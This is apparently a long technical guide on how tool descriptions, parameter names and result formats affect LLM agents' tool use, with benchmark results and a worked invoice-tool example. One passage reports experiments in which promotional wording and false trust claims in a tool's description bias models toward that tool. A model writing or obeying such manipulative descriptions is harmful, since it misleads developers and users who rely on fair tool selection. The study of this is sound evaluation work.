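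The fuller description should state every relevant fact from the code without giving away the answer. In SPRING-5, accurate text removed nearly all of the excess cost that Huang's planted defects had caused the weaker model. A developer can't always be sure that the added facts caused an improvement, because extra words can change a model's behaviour even when they contain no information. One safeguard is to test a third version that is as long as the fuller one but adds no facts.

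Removing the other tools often helps, but seldom fixes everything. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on desktop computer tasks fell from 20.5% to 15.5% without a filter that selected relevant tools. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), the best agent based on GPT-4o completed only 71% of its tasks even after the researchers removed 90% of the tools. When Huang tested each tool alone, with four others and with nine others, the weaker model's cost stayed between 13.3 and 13.8 times the ideal. Huang deliberately used dissimilar tools, so the results would probably differ for a catalogue full of near-duplicates.

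If removing the other tools fixes the failure, the developer should put them back in a different order before rewriting anything. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools with identical descriptions. It correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

### Supplying the correct earlier steps

Researchers call this method teacher forcing. The harness records the model's choice at each step but continues with the correct call, so a mistake at one step can't affect the next. *TRACER* (2026) contrasts teacher forcing with free running, in which the agent's own calls stay in the conversation and errors build up.

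For example, a model that has to find Acme's ID before it calls `list_invoices` might pick the ID of a different company, Acme Holdings. Its next call will then return the wrong invoices, however good the description of `list_invoices` is. To test that description alone, the developer replaces the model's search and its result with a correct search and result, then lets the model continue.

The method also locates the weak step in a long task. Suppose a task has three steps and the model completes it 73% of the time. It might succeed at each step 90% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), or it might always get two steps right and fail the third 27% of the time. The overall score is the same in both cases, but the developer should concentrate on one tool only in the second.

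Guo and colleagues used teacher forcing to compare tool descriptions. They argue that any remaining failure must come from misunderstanding the current tool's description, but a faulty key or a weak model can also cause a failure. Their test counted a step as successful if the model chose the correct tool and the call ran, so it would have passed a model that misread cents as dollars.

Correct earlier steps can also make a task easier by showing the model what a valid ID looks like. A test that supplies them doesn't measure whether the model can recover from its own mistakes. Teacher forcing is good for diagnosis, but the final test of a description should therefore use free running, as Guo's team did when they offered agents up to 150 additional tools.

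### How much wording alone can change

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih and Wang isolate the effect of the description. They took 258 BFCL tasks that each needed one tool and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran each task with the two tools in both orders. One edit claimed that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible".

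GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. When the researchers combined several edits, including a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, the ratios rose to 12.2 and 11.2. The wording changed which copy the models used, but they completed about as many tasks correctly as they did with two unedited copies.

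Wording can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) gave models three versions of one tool's description. On questions about graphs, Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs, depending on the version. Llama-3.1-8B's rate varied much less, between 79% and 87%.

The most careful comparison of different parts of a tool definition is from October 2026. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five jobs, such as sending an email. Every tool on offer could do the job, and the tools differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input schema. The researchers separated the effect of that difference from the effect of the tools' order with this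 model:

Pr(choose tool *i*) = exp(*βx<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*βx<sub>j</sub>* + *γ<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if tool *i* has the version under test and 0 otherwise, and *γ<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage of its place in the list. The version under test multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by e<sup>*β*</sup>. When GPT-5.4 mini chose among three weather tools, a fuller description multiplied the odds by about 2.8 (*β* = 1.02), and naming the input `location` instead of `input` multiplied them by about 85 (*β* = 4.44).

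Schema changes had the largest and most consistent effects. Fuller descriptions clearly increased a tool's use in 21 of 30 combinations of model and job, and never clearly reduced it. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of the 29 combinations where the researchers could estimate one.

For email tools, renaming the input `to` as `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The models probably took `recipient_id` to mean an internal ID, but the user had supplied an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools' fields had the same explanation, so a one-sentence description can make up for a misleading parameter name.

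These experiments measure preferences between working tools, so they don't show how many tasks fail because of poor wording. Zheng and colleagues measured failures in ToolRobustBench by running seven models on 15,456 short tests with 16 tools. The models passed 97.9% of the unaltered tests, 93.0% when the researchers disguised the tools' names, and 92.7% when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. They passed only 45.5% when the researchers altered the tools' results, for instance by removing fields or adding competing values. The gap depends partly on how severely the researchers altered each part, but a developer who looks only at descriptions could miss a larger problem in what the tool returns.

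### Missing text and misleading text

A description can omit something or be wrong, and these faults can have different effects. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) tested both with GPT-4o on tasks where the model writes a program that calls several tools. A plain agent wrote the program once. Another agent first turned the task and the documentation into a checklist, then revised its program until it met the checklist.

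The researchers either cut the end off each tool's description or replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones such as `arg0`. They ran each version ten times.

| Documentation | Plain agent's success (%) | Success with a checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Last 25% removed | 37.7 | 59.2 |
| Last 50% removed | 36.5 | 55.0 |
| Last 75% removed | 35.2 | 56.0 |
| Wrong parameter names | 60.0 | 42.1 |

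Removing the last quarter of the descriptions lowered the plain agent's score by 34 points, and removing more made little further difference, so the descriptions must have contained something important near the end. Wrong parameter names lowered the score by only 11 points, perhaps because a program can often pass values by position without naming them.

The checklist helped when the documentation was incomplete but lowered scores when it was wrong. With wrong parameter names, the agent using the checklist scored 17.9 points lower than the plain agent (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 23.7). It had copied the wrong names into its checklist and then changed correct calls to match them.

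When a developer tests a fuller description, each added statement has to match the code. Otherwise the new text may cause failures of its own, and the developer may conclude that the old description was fine. Descriptions can also become misleading after release, for example when someone renames a parameter and leaves the text unchanged.

### Names or descriptions?

Results differ on whether a tool's name or its description matters more. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested an agent that fixes broken Android projects. Replacing the tools' names with labels such as `tool_A` barely changed its success rate, from 74.0% to 73.5%, while masking keywords in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4%. But *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) removed one piece of documentation at a time from GPT-4o's tools and found that removing the name reduced success in all three areas tested. *Don't Adapt Small Language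 Models for Tools* (2025) found that more familiar tool names raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of choosing the right tool from 58.1% to 62.9%.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because names and descriptions overlap. In *Live API-Bench*, replacing names with meaningless ones such as `func_12` reduced performance by about 3% on a set of tools with informative descriptions, but to almost zero on two sets with much more generic descriptions. A name matters most when the description doesn't make clear what the tool does. In the study by Li and colleagues, even the short descriptions covered the tool's purpose, so the name added little.

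The answer also depends on the model. In *DOCSCHISEL*, 12 of 17 pieces of documentation helped at least one of GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but didn't help another on the same job with the same type of agent. A developer can find out whether a particular tool's description is to blame by giving the tool a neutral name and rerunning the tests. If the score drops sharply, the model was relying on the name for something the description should explain.

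### Deleting one sentence about "#"

Huang adapted seven tools from the retail part of τ-bench. With the original descriptions, the model solved the tasks for all seven tools in the ideal number of calls. Deleting the warning about "#" from the order-lookup tool's description raised the number of calls for that tool's tasks to 17.4 times the ideal.

This experiment reverses the one with a fuller description, removing text instead of adding it. The model, code, tasks and answer key stayed the same, so the missing text is the only systematic difference. Each wrong run counts as 25 calls, so if the ideal is one call per task, a figure of 17.4 means that about two-thirds of the runs ended in a wrong answer, not that the model made 17 times as many calls.

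Removing the maintainers' clarifications made a measurable difference for only one of the seven tools, so the case doesn't show that every such sentence is essential.

### The 121 queries that neither model answered

Huang created the defect in the "#" case. To look for defects in descriptions as published, Huang ran 323 BFCL queries, covering 20 functions, on two versions of GPT-5.6. The stronger model answered 200 correctly, and the weaker one answered 94.5% of those correctly. Neither model answered 121 of the queries correctly, so Huang read all 121 and assigned each failure a cause.

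| Cause | Queries | Could a better description fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The description recommends a value that the declared type forbids | 50 | Yes |
| The model adds an optional input nobody asked for | 20 | Yes |
| The description omits the form a value should take | 2 | Yes |
| The request gives a date with no year | 10 | No |
| The key writes the same kind of name in two ways | 10 | No |
| The key expects a value the request never mentions | 8 | No |
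| The key expects an input missing from the schema | 7 | No |
| The key expects a value the schema excludes | 4 | No |
| The model works out a date incorrectly | 4 | No |
| The values differ for some other reason | 4 | No |
| The model chooses the wrong function | 2 | No |

The models chose the right function for 119 of the 121 queries, so removing the other tools would have made almost no difference. For 78 queries, both models made exactly the same rejected call, which suggests a shared cause rather than chance.

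The largest group shows how a description can mislead two models in the same way. A music search function has an input called `year`, which the schema declares as an integer. Its description recommends entering "dontcare" to include songs from any year, but the input doesn't accept text. The answer key accepts calls that omit the year, but the description doesn't mention this option, so the models invented a year or entered 0.

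Across all the calls, the models entered a placeholder of this kind in 721 of the 3,577 text values and in none of the 1,897 numbers and true-or-false values. They followed the advice where the schema allowed it. The description of `year` should say to omit the input when the user doesn't specify one.

Headroom is the share of failures that a better description could remove. Here it is an estimated 72 of 121, or 60%, based on one researcher's reading. This is an upper limit, since a rewrite may not succeed. Huang's most successful automatic method on these queries fixed only four of the 50 with a forbidden value.

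In 32 of the other 49 failures, the test itself was flawed because the request lacked necessary information or the key was inconsistent or impossible to satisfy. Another seven needed an input that wasn't in the schema, so fixing them would require changing the schema. A developer who blamed the descriptions for all 121 failures would have spent time rewriting descriptions that weren't the problem.

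### Do stronger models make descriptions matter less?

A reasonable objection to this work is that better models will need less help, because they know more about how software usually works and can try a call, study the result and correct themselves. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) supports this view with a test of agents that examine digital models of buildings. Access to documentation raised the weaker language model's accuracy by 4.9 points but made no measurable difference to the stronger one. However, the documentation covered a mature public software library that the stronger model had probably encountered in training, which makes it an easier case than a company's private billing tool.

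Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, removed all the descriptions from a set of tools and tested nine older models on 212 tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost about as much as the 72B version, so the larger model wasn't less dependent on descriptions. With only 212 tasks, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

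Strong models tend to gain little from better descriptions on public benchmarks. On an earlier version of BFCL, rewriting the descriptions with Guo and colleagues' method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by up to 1.43 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by up to 2.39. The gains may be small partly because most queries can already be answered from the original descriptions, as Huang found for his sample, so even perfect descriptions couldn't raise the total much.

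The stronger GPT-5.6 model provides a more direct test. The objection is right for the four SPRING-5 tools that only the weaker model had trouble with, which deal with access rights, invoice totals, price histories and shift schedules. On the other 16, the stronger model's cost was still at least 1.66 times the ideal. Huang chose rules that are hard to guess, so we can infer little from 16 out of 20 about how many ordinary tools have this problem. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which may solve more of the 20.

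The BFCL queries are better evidence that the problem remains, because nobody planted their defects. The stronger model failed 72 queries for reasons that a better description could address. In 50 of them, the instructions were impossible to follow, and even the stronger model could not reliably tell what the author had meant.

More reasoning may even make a model more responsive to wording. Of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most affected by the claim that a tool was the most effective, using tools with that claim about 17 times as often as competing tools. This is only one model, and the researchers present the link with reasoning as a hypothesis.

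Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes when a tool follows a common convention or its results reveal the error. But they can't deduce an arbitrary rule from a description that omits it. If `list_invoices` returns 125000 with no unit, even an excellent model has to find other evidence, ask the user or guess. If the developer later switches to a cheaper model, it may guess wrong where the stronger one guessed right, so passing the test with a strong model is a poor reason to leave the unit out.

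## Rewriting a description and testing the rewrite

When a tool definition leaves out a fact, a developer should check whether another part of the tool would be easier or safer to change before rewriting the description. Adding a sentence to the description is the quickest repair, but the model still has to apply that sentence correctly on every call. If `list_invoices` returned dollars, for example, the model would not have to convert anything.

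### Choosing a remedy

The traces usually suggest where to start.

| What goes wrong | What to change first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges when to use the tool or what it covers | Description | Mention that the results include paid invoices |
| It enters the wrong kind of value | Parameter name or type | Rename `since` as `due_since` |
| It sends a malformed value and gives up | Error message | "Use an ID such as C-2087" |
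| It misreads a returned value | Result format | Return dollars instead of cents |
| It confuses two tools, or needs several calls for one simple job | Number of tools | Merge two tools, or split one |
| A mistake would be costly | Check in the code | Refuse to cancel a paid invoice |

Anthropic recommends describing a tool the way you would explain it to a new colleague, including background that experienced staff take for granted, such as special query formats and in-house terms. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

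Small models may also benefit from familiar names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* asks a model 32 times to name a tool or parameter from its description, then picks the reply with the most near-duplicates. With the new names, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at recognising that no available tool was suitable rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. In some of the other tests, names chosen by two people with software engineering backgrounds worked better, so a developer with only a few tools can choose names by hand.

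A good error message explains how to correct the call. In SPRING-5, two tools differed only in their error messages, and the one whose messages explained the correction had less than half the cost of the other. But an error message helps only when the code can detect the mistake, so it can't help a model that misreads an amount in cents.

Tool results should contain what the model needs for its next step and little else. Anthropic found that replacing long random identifiers with readable names made Claude more accurate at retrieving information. Anthropic also suggests letting the model choose between short and detailed results. In its Slack example, the short version takes 72 tokens instead of 206 but omits the IDs that some later calls require.

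Merging tools can prevent a model from choosing the wrong tool or calling tools in the wrong order. In Anthropic's example, a single `schedule_event` tool finds a free time and books it, replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. When many tools share a rule, such as giving amounts in cents, the developer can state it once in the agent's general instructions. *JTPRO* does this automatically and keeps the details that distinguish one tool from another in each tool's definition.

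Rewording can't separate two tools that do the same job. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft chat assistant that directs requests to nine skills, such as people search and email. They suggest redrawing the boundaries between skills when a rewritten description greatly improves results on the queries that guided the rewrite but not on new ones. The advice is sensible, but their evidence for it is weak. They report that the rewrites for two skills followed this pattern and failed to beat the hand-tuned descriptions on the final test, but their results table shows both rewrites scoring slightly higher.

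### Two ways to repair `list_invoices`

Suppose the developer can't change the billing tool's code. The definition below changes only the text and refers to the customer search as `find_customer`.

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "Lists a customer's invoices due on or after a given date, both paid and unpaid. Use it for what we have billed a customer or what a customer still owes. For money received, use list_payments. Amounts are in US cents: 4999 means $49.99. The tool can't filter by issue date. To find invoices issued since a date, pass that date and ignore any invoice issued earlier. Changes no data.",
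  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "An ID such as C-2087, from find_customer"
      },
      "since": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "Earliest due date to include. Use 2000-01-01 for all invoices"
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "since"]
  }
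}
```

Each addition addresses a mistake that the test tasks can reveal. Stating the unit should prevent the $125,000 answer. The advice about issue dates should stop the model from counting Acme's September invoice in its billing since 1 October. The advised method works because no invoice falls due before the company issues it. The early date in the description of `since` helps with the question about what Acme still owes.

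The examples $49.99 and C-2087 don't appear in the test tasks. If the description used $1,250 or C-1042, the model might pass a test by copying the example.

This version should help, but it leaves the model with a lot to do. For the Acme question, it must discard the September invoice and convert the amount. If the developer can change the code, most of that work disappears:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
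  "description": "Lists a customer's invoices, both paid and unpaid. For money received, use list_payments. Omit both dates to get every invoice. Changes no data.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^C-[0-9]+$",
        "description": "An ID such as C-2087, from find_customer"
      },
      "issued_since": {
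        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "Earliest issue date to include"
      },
      "due_since": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "Earliest due date to include"
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  }
}
```

The tool would also return each amount in a field such as `amount_usd`, with the value "1250.00".

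| Mistake | After changing only the text | After changing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading cents as dollars | The model must convert every amount | The amount is already in dollars |
| Counting by due date | The model must discard some invoices | The model picks the input that matches the question |
| Missing an old unpaid invoice | The model must enter an early date | The model can omit the date |
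| Entering "1042" as the ID | The call may fail without explanation | Schema validation can reject the call and show the correct form |

Changing the unit or a parameter name could break other programs that use the tool. The developer can avoid this by making the changes in the layer that connects the agent to the billing system. Returning both cents and dollars would be a poor compromise, because the model could still report the wrong field.

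The new version has risks too, because its optional inputs let the model add restrictions that the user didn't request. Such restrictions caused 20 of the 121 BFCL failures that Huang examined, so the developer has to test the new version as thoroughly as the original.

### How automatic rewriting works

A person who knows the code can rewrite one tool definition quickly, but a company may have hundreds of tools. Researchers have automated the work in several ways, which differ mainly in the evidence the rewriting program uses.

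An early method, *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024), used only each tool's existing documentation. ChatGPT condensed it into a short description and added an example with input values. On ToolBench, a collection of public web services, this cut the average length from 2,530 tokens to 748, and GPT-4's success rate on difficult requests rose from 46% to 70%.

EASYTOOL has been less reliable with newer models. In *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it lowered GPT-4o's score on StableToolBench, a more stable version of ToolBench, from 62.8% to 61.1%, although it helped three other models. Guo and colleagues also found that it did worse than the original text on that benchmark with GPT-4.1. They think this is because Yuan's team designed the prompts for older models. But in the same study, EASYTOOL beat the original text on tools for a film database and for Spotify, so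 the result depends on the tools as well as the model. No summary can supply a fact missing from the documentation, such as the unit in `list_invoices`.

A program can learn more by calling the tool. *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced DRAFT, which tries inputs, observes the results, revises the documentation and repeats. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) points out that people can review the changes because they are in ordinary language. With `list_invoices`, trial calls could reveal that `since` filters by due date, because the results would include some invoices issued before `since` but none due before it. The calls wouldn't reveal the unit unless the results contained some other clue.

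Fang and colleagues' method, PLAY2PROMPT, turns trial calls into test tasks. When a call works, a language model writes a question that the call would answer, together with the answer. The program then scores several rewrites of the tool's description on these tasks and improves the best ones. On BFCL tasks that run real functions, the new descriptions raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 85.9% to 89.9%, and adding examples of correct calls raised it to 92.9%. The answer keys are a potential weakness. If the model that writes the tasks mistakes cents for dollars, the key will contain the same error, and a correct description may lose points.

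*DOCSCHISEL* uses tasks with known answers instead, and learns from the agent's failures:

1. The agent attempts the tasks, and the program collects the failed traces.
2. A language model compares each trace with the correct solution and suggests which parts of the documentation may be responsible.
3. It plans what to add, remove or refine, such as a usage example or a rule about valid inputs.
4. It applies the plan to the original text, not to the latest rewrite, so that the meaning doesn't drift.
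5. The agent tries again. The program keeps the new version as a candidate if it does at least as well as the original on separate validation tasks.

After five rounds, the program chooses the candidate with the best validation score. On held-out tasks, the average success rate was 96% higher than with the original documentation. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 39%. Results varied greatly with the model that did the rewriting. In the data analysis tests, the agent succeeded on 56.25% of tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the documentation, but on only 21.25% when GPT-4o did. With only 207 validation tasks for 74 tools, the program probably chose some candidates by luck.

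Guo and colleagues used a method called Trace-Free+ to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to improve a new tool's description without calling the tool or running an agent. To create the training data, a language model rewrote the descriptions of 991 existing tools, first following general writing guidelines and then adding rules learned from an agent's failures. Qwen3-4B learned to produce these improved descriptions from each tool's original definition. Some training examples also included a summary of the agent's runs. Examples without a summary made up 10% of the first training stage and 90% of the second, which prepared the model to work without run summaries.

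With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Trace-Free+ raised the success rate on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. Following the writing guidelines alone raised it to 41.5%, so a developer can get most of that gain from an ordinary prompt. On single-step requests, the guidelines did slightly better than Trace-Free+.

Trace-Free+ had a larger advantage in bigger catalogues. As the researchers added up to 150 tools, the success rate on multi-step requests was on average 61% higher with Trace-Free+ than with the original descriptions, and the drop caused by the extra tools was 29% smaller. Both figures are relative. About 90% of the added tools were chosen at random from other categories, so the test measures how well a model copes with a large catalogue more than how well it distinguishes similar tools.

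A program that sees only the definition has to infer any missing rules. For a tool that rates how walkable an address is, Trace-Free+ wrote that the `bike` input accepts only the value "1". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent restrictions, but they haven't measured how often.

Developers can also give the traces to a general-purpose model to revise the tools. Anthropic did this with Claude for its Slack and Asana tools. On held-out tasks, the revised tools outperformed even those its researchers had carefully written by hand. Claude could change the code as well as the text, so the gains don't show the effect of better descriptions alone.

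Results differ on how many rounds of rewriting are worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues used F1, a score that combines precision and recall, to measure how well a model selected tools from ToolBench. One rewrite based on known selection errors raised F1 by 4.45 percentage points, compared with 4.65 for up to ten rounds and 5.07 for up to thirty. But in *DOCSCHISEL*, five rounds gave a success rate 80% higher than one round. That test covered the whole task, including input values and the final result, so there were more kinds of mistakes to fix. A developer could start with one rewrite and continue only if the traces still contain mistakes that a better description could prevent.

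### Five methods on the same 20 tools

Huang used SPRING-5 to compare five ways of repairing the planted defects. For each method, he calculated how much of the excess cost it removed:

gap closed = (original cost index − new cost index) / (original cost index − 1)

A score of 0% means no improvement over the defective descriptions, and 100% means the agent made the ideal number of calls and answered every task correctly. The results below are for the weaker GPT-5.6 model.

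| Method | What the rewriter reads | Gap closed (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASYTOOL | The tool definition | 1.0 | −10.3 to 12.3 |
| DRAFT | The results of its own trial calls | 10.4 | −1.4 to 25.6 |
| Online loop | One trace at a time | 12.9 | −2.8 to 32.6 |
| Batch rewrite | All training traces at once | 32.9 | 14.4 to 55.0 |
| Batch rewrite with labels | All training traces, with each answer marked right or wrong | 58.2 | 35.2 to 79.5 |

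Huang wrote his own versions of EASYTOOL and DRAFT, so their scores may differ from those of the original software. The intervals for the first three methods all include zero, and the test can't reliably rank them. EASYTOOL's low score is unsurprising, because the definitions it was given didn't include the missing rules.

The batch rewrite did better than the online loop mainly because it read more traces. In this comparison it read 172, while the loop read only 24 because few runs triggered a review. Huang then limited how many traces the batch method could read:

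| Method | Traces read | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Online loop | 23 | 10.6 |
| Batch rewrite | 20 | 14.2 |
| Batch rewrite | 60 | 24.9 |
| Batch rewrite | 172 | 34.0 |

With about the same number of traces, the two methods differed by only 3.6 points (interval −9.8 to 16.3). Reading every trace instead of one per tool added 19.7 points (interval 3.5 to 39.9). Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the extra traces, although the first comparison is too imprecise to rule out some benefit from reading them together.

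The Acme example suggests why more traces help. If every invoice in a trace was both issued and due after the start date, the trace is consistent with filtering by either date. Another trace might include an invoice issued before the start date, which would rule out filtering by issue date.

Huang treats the method with correctness labels as an upper limit, because an agent in everyday use doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. But a developer who has written test tasks with known answers has those labels. The labelled method also rewrote the descriptions over several rounds, so the labels may not account for the whole difference between 32.9% and 58.2%.

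Huang's own honest descriptions closed 98.4% of the gap in a later run. He knew which rule was missing from each tool, but none of the five programs had access to the code. So for a private tool like `list_invoices`, it makes sense to start with the code or the person who wrote it, and use the traces to find out which facts the model needs.

### How an accurate rewrite can cause mistakes

Improving one tool's description can lead the model to call a different tool. In SPRING-5, the original description of `regional_index` was "Search the regional document index for a region." An automatic rewrite added that the user must have permission to access the region. The addition was true and addressed the planted defect. But the catalogue also contained `capability_probe`, a tool with a similar purpose, and the words about permission led the model to call that tool instead.

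Huang found no calls to the wrong tool in 2,064 runs with the original or honest descriptions, in catalogues of five or ten tools. With the automatic rewrites, the wrong calls numbered 10 of 416, 5 of 417, 11 of 388 and 1 of 391 in four sets of runs. Each time, the model called `capability_probe` instead of `regional_index`, so a test that offered only `regional_index` would have missed the problem. The rates are low partly because Huang made most of the tools very different from each other.

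A similar problem occurred on BFCL, which deliberately includes functions that resemble each other. After an automatic rewrite of one description, the model chose the correct function for 87.5% of that set of queries, down from 100%, and its calls became less accurate. Huang thought the new text read better on its own. The test averaged only about 16 queries per function, so the drop may represent just one or two queries.

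The new description of `list_invoices` could have the same effect. It mentions money received to direct the model to `list_payments`, but those words might also lead the model to call `list_invoices` for questions about payments. The model could also make the opposite mistake and call `list_payments` for questions about invoices, because the description refers to it.

It doesn't necessarily help to also rewrite the description of the tool that the model most often confuses with the target. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the average gain on ToolBench was 4.54 points, compared with 4.51 for rewriting only the target's description.

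### Testing the whole catalogue before accepting a rewrite

A developer can test a rewrite in four steps:

1. Check every new statement against the code.
2. Run the old and new versions on held-out tasks for the edited tool, with the full production catalogue available.
3. Run both versions on tasks for the other tools and on control tasks. In a very large catalogue, use all the tasks for similar tools and a sample of the rest.
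4. Compare the results separately for each tool, because a gain for one can hide a loss for another.

*DOCSCHISEL* checks each candidate description on tasks that require the edited tool. This can show that the model has started calling a different tool on those tasks, but not that it has started calling the edited tool on tasks meant for neighbouring tools. Step 3 is meant to catch the second problem.

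Here is an invented result for the new `list_invoices` description:

| Correct tool | Tasks | Passed with old description | Passed with new description |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| `list_payments` | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Another tool | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| No tool | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 89 |

Suppose the new description fixed ten invoice tasks and broke one. McNemar's test gives *p* ≈ 0.01, which is good evidence of an improvement on those tasks. But the new description also broke four payment tasks and fixed none. A developer who looked only at the last row might miss this and accept the rewrite, because the total went up. The payment failures could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.13), but that doesn't show the rewrite is safe. The developer should read the four traces and run all the payment tasks several more times with both versions.

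A small test can easily miss a rare mix-up. If the model chose the wrong tool in 2.4% of calls, as in one of Huang's sets of runs, a test of 60 independent calls would contain no mistakes about 23% of the time. Even if all 60 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Extra tasks are most useful for tools with similar purposes or vocabulary.

The test should present the tool catalogue to the model in the same way as in production. Some systems give the model a fixed list of tools, while others first search a large collection for likely tools. Zhou and colleagues found that descriptions optimised for short, fixed lists improved F1 by only 0.4 to 1.0 points when the system had to search about 16,000 tools first. Descriptions optimised for search improved it by 3.7 to 4.5 points.

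If several descriptions change at once, the developer should also test them together. Zhou and colleagues replaced one skill's description at a time in the Microsoft assistant and left the others unchanged. This makes it easier to trace an effect to a particular rewrite, but it can't reveal a conflict between two new descriptions.

The tasks for this test should be separate from the training tasks. One version of Huang's batch method set aside 30% of the training tasks to decide whether to accept each rewrite. It closed 8.5 points less of the gap than the version without this check (interval 0.7 to 19.4), because the rewriter had fewer traces to learn from. Writing new tasks takes more work but leaves all the training tasks for the rewriter.

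If the repeat runs confirm that the new `list_invoices` description leads the model to call that tool for payment questions, the developer could shorten the description's reference to payments or make the purpose of `list_payments` clearer. The developer then needs to test the revised catalogue on new payment tasks, because the old ones were used to guide the rewrite.

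## Keeping the tests valid after release

A model that uses a tool correctly at release can start misusing it later, even if nobody changes the tool's code. The usual causes are a new model version, a changed system prompt, an edited description, a renamed parameter or a new tool in the catalogue. So developers need to keep testing after release, monitor real use, and update the test tasks as the tools and models change.

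### What can change around a tool

A new model may react differently to the same text. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models do. Instructions written to stop a model from skipping a tool may make these newer models call the tool too often. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when..."

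According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions. That could help with the billing request that doesn't name a customer, but hurt on "What does Acme still owe us?", where the model should choose a start date itself.

A single line in the system prompt can also make a model perform worse. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that after users complained about this and two other changes, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after release.

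If another company runs the tool, its code may change without the developer knowing. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared versions of several MCP servers and found that a call to create a GitHub repository without specifying its visibility made a public repository in version 1.3 of GitHub's server and a private one in version 1.4.

Tools often change after release. *MCPEvol-Bench* traced the history of 515 MCP servers and found that 32.5% of their original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been dropped. The researchers then had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers over five rounds. GPT-5.4's average task-completion score, given by an LLM judge on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 7.23 to 6.24.

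That drop doesn't prove that the changes made the tools worse, because the researchers had written and checked the tasks on the original servers. When they tested real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on older ones. Scores may therefore fall whenever the tools differ from those the tasks were written for, whether newer or older.

### Two studies of changed tool definitions

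Interface drift is a change in what the model sees of its tools while the tools keep doing the same job. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested its effect on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 300 requests based on conversations, each with one suitable tool. They added outdated examples or marketing language to the tool's description, renamed or reordered its parameters, or added a second tool with an overlapping description. A program checked the model's calls against an answer key adjusted for the new names.

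| Change | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 |
| Parameters | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
| Similar tool added | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |

The drops from changing descriptions and parameters amount to about four and two requests, respectively, and could easily be chance. Even the score before any change varied by a point between runs. Adding a tool lowered the score by about 14 requests, but it also gave the model a choice of tools for the first time. Adding one to a catalogue of 50 might have a smaller effect.

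Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested heavier changes on 200 BFCL requests. GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Across both sets, Qwen3.5-9B failed 67 requests that it had handled correctly before the changes. In 65 of these, the call was invalid or incomplete, so a schema check could detect the fault. Sending the specific errors back to the model fixed 52.

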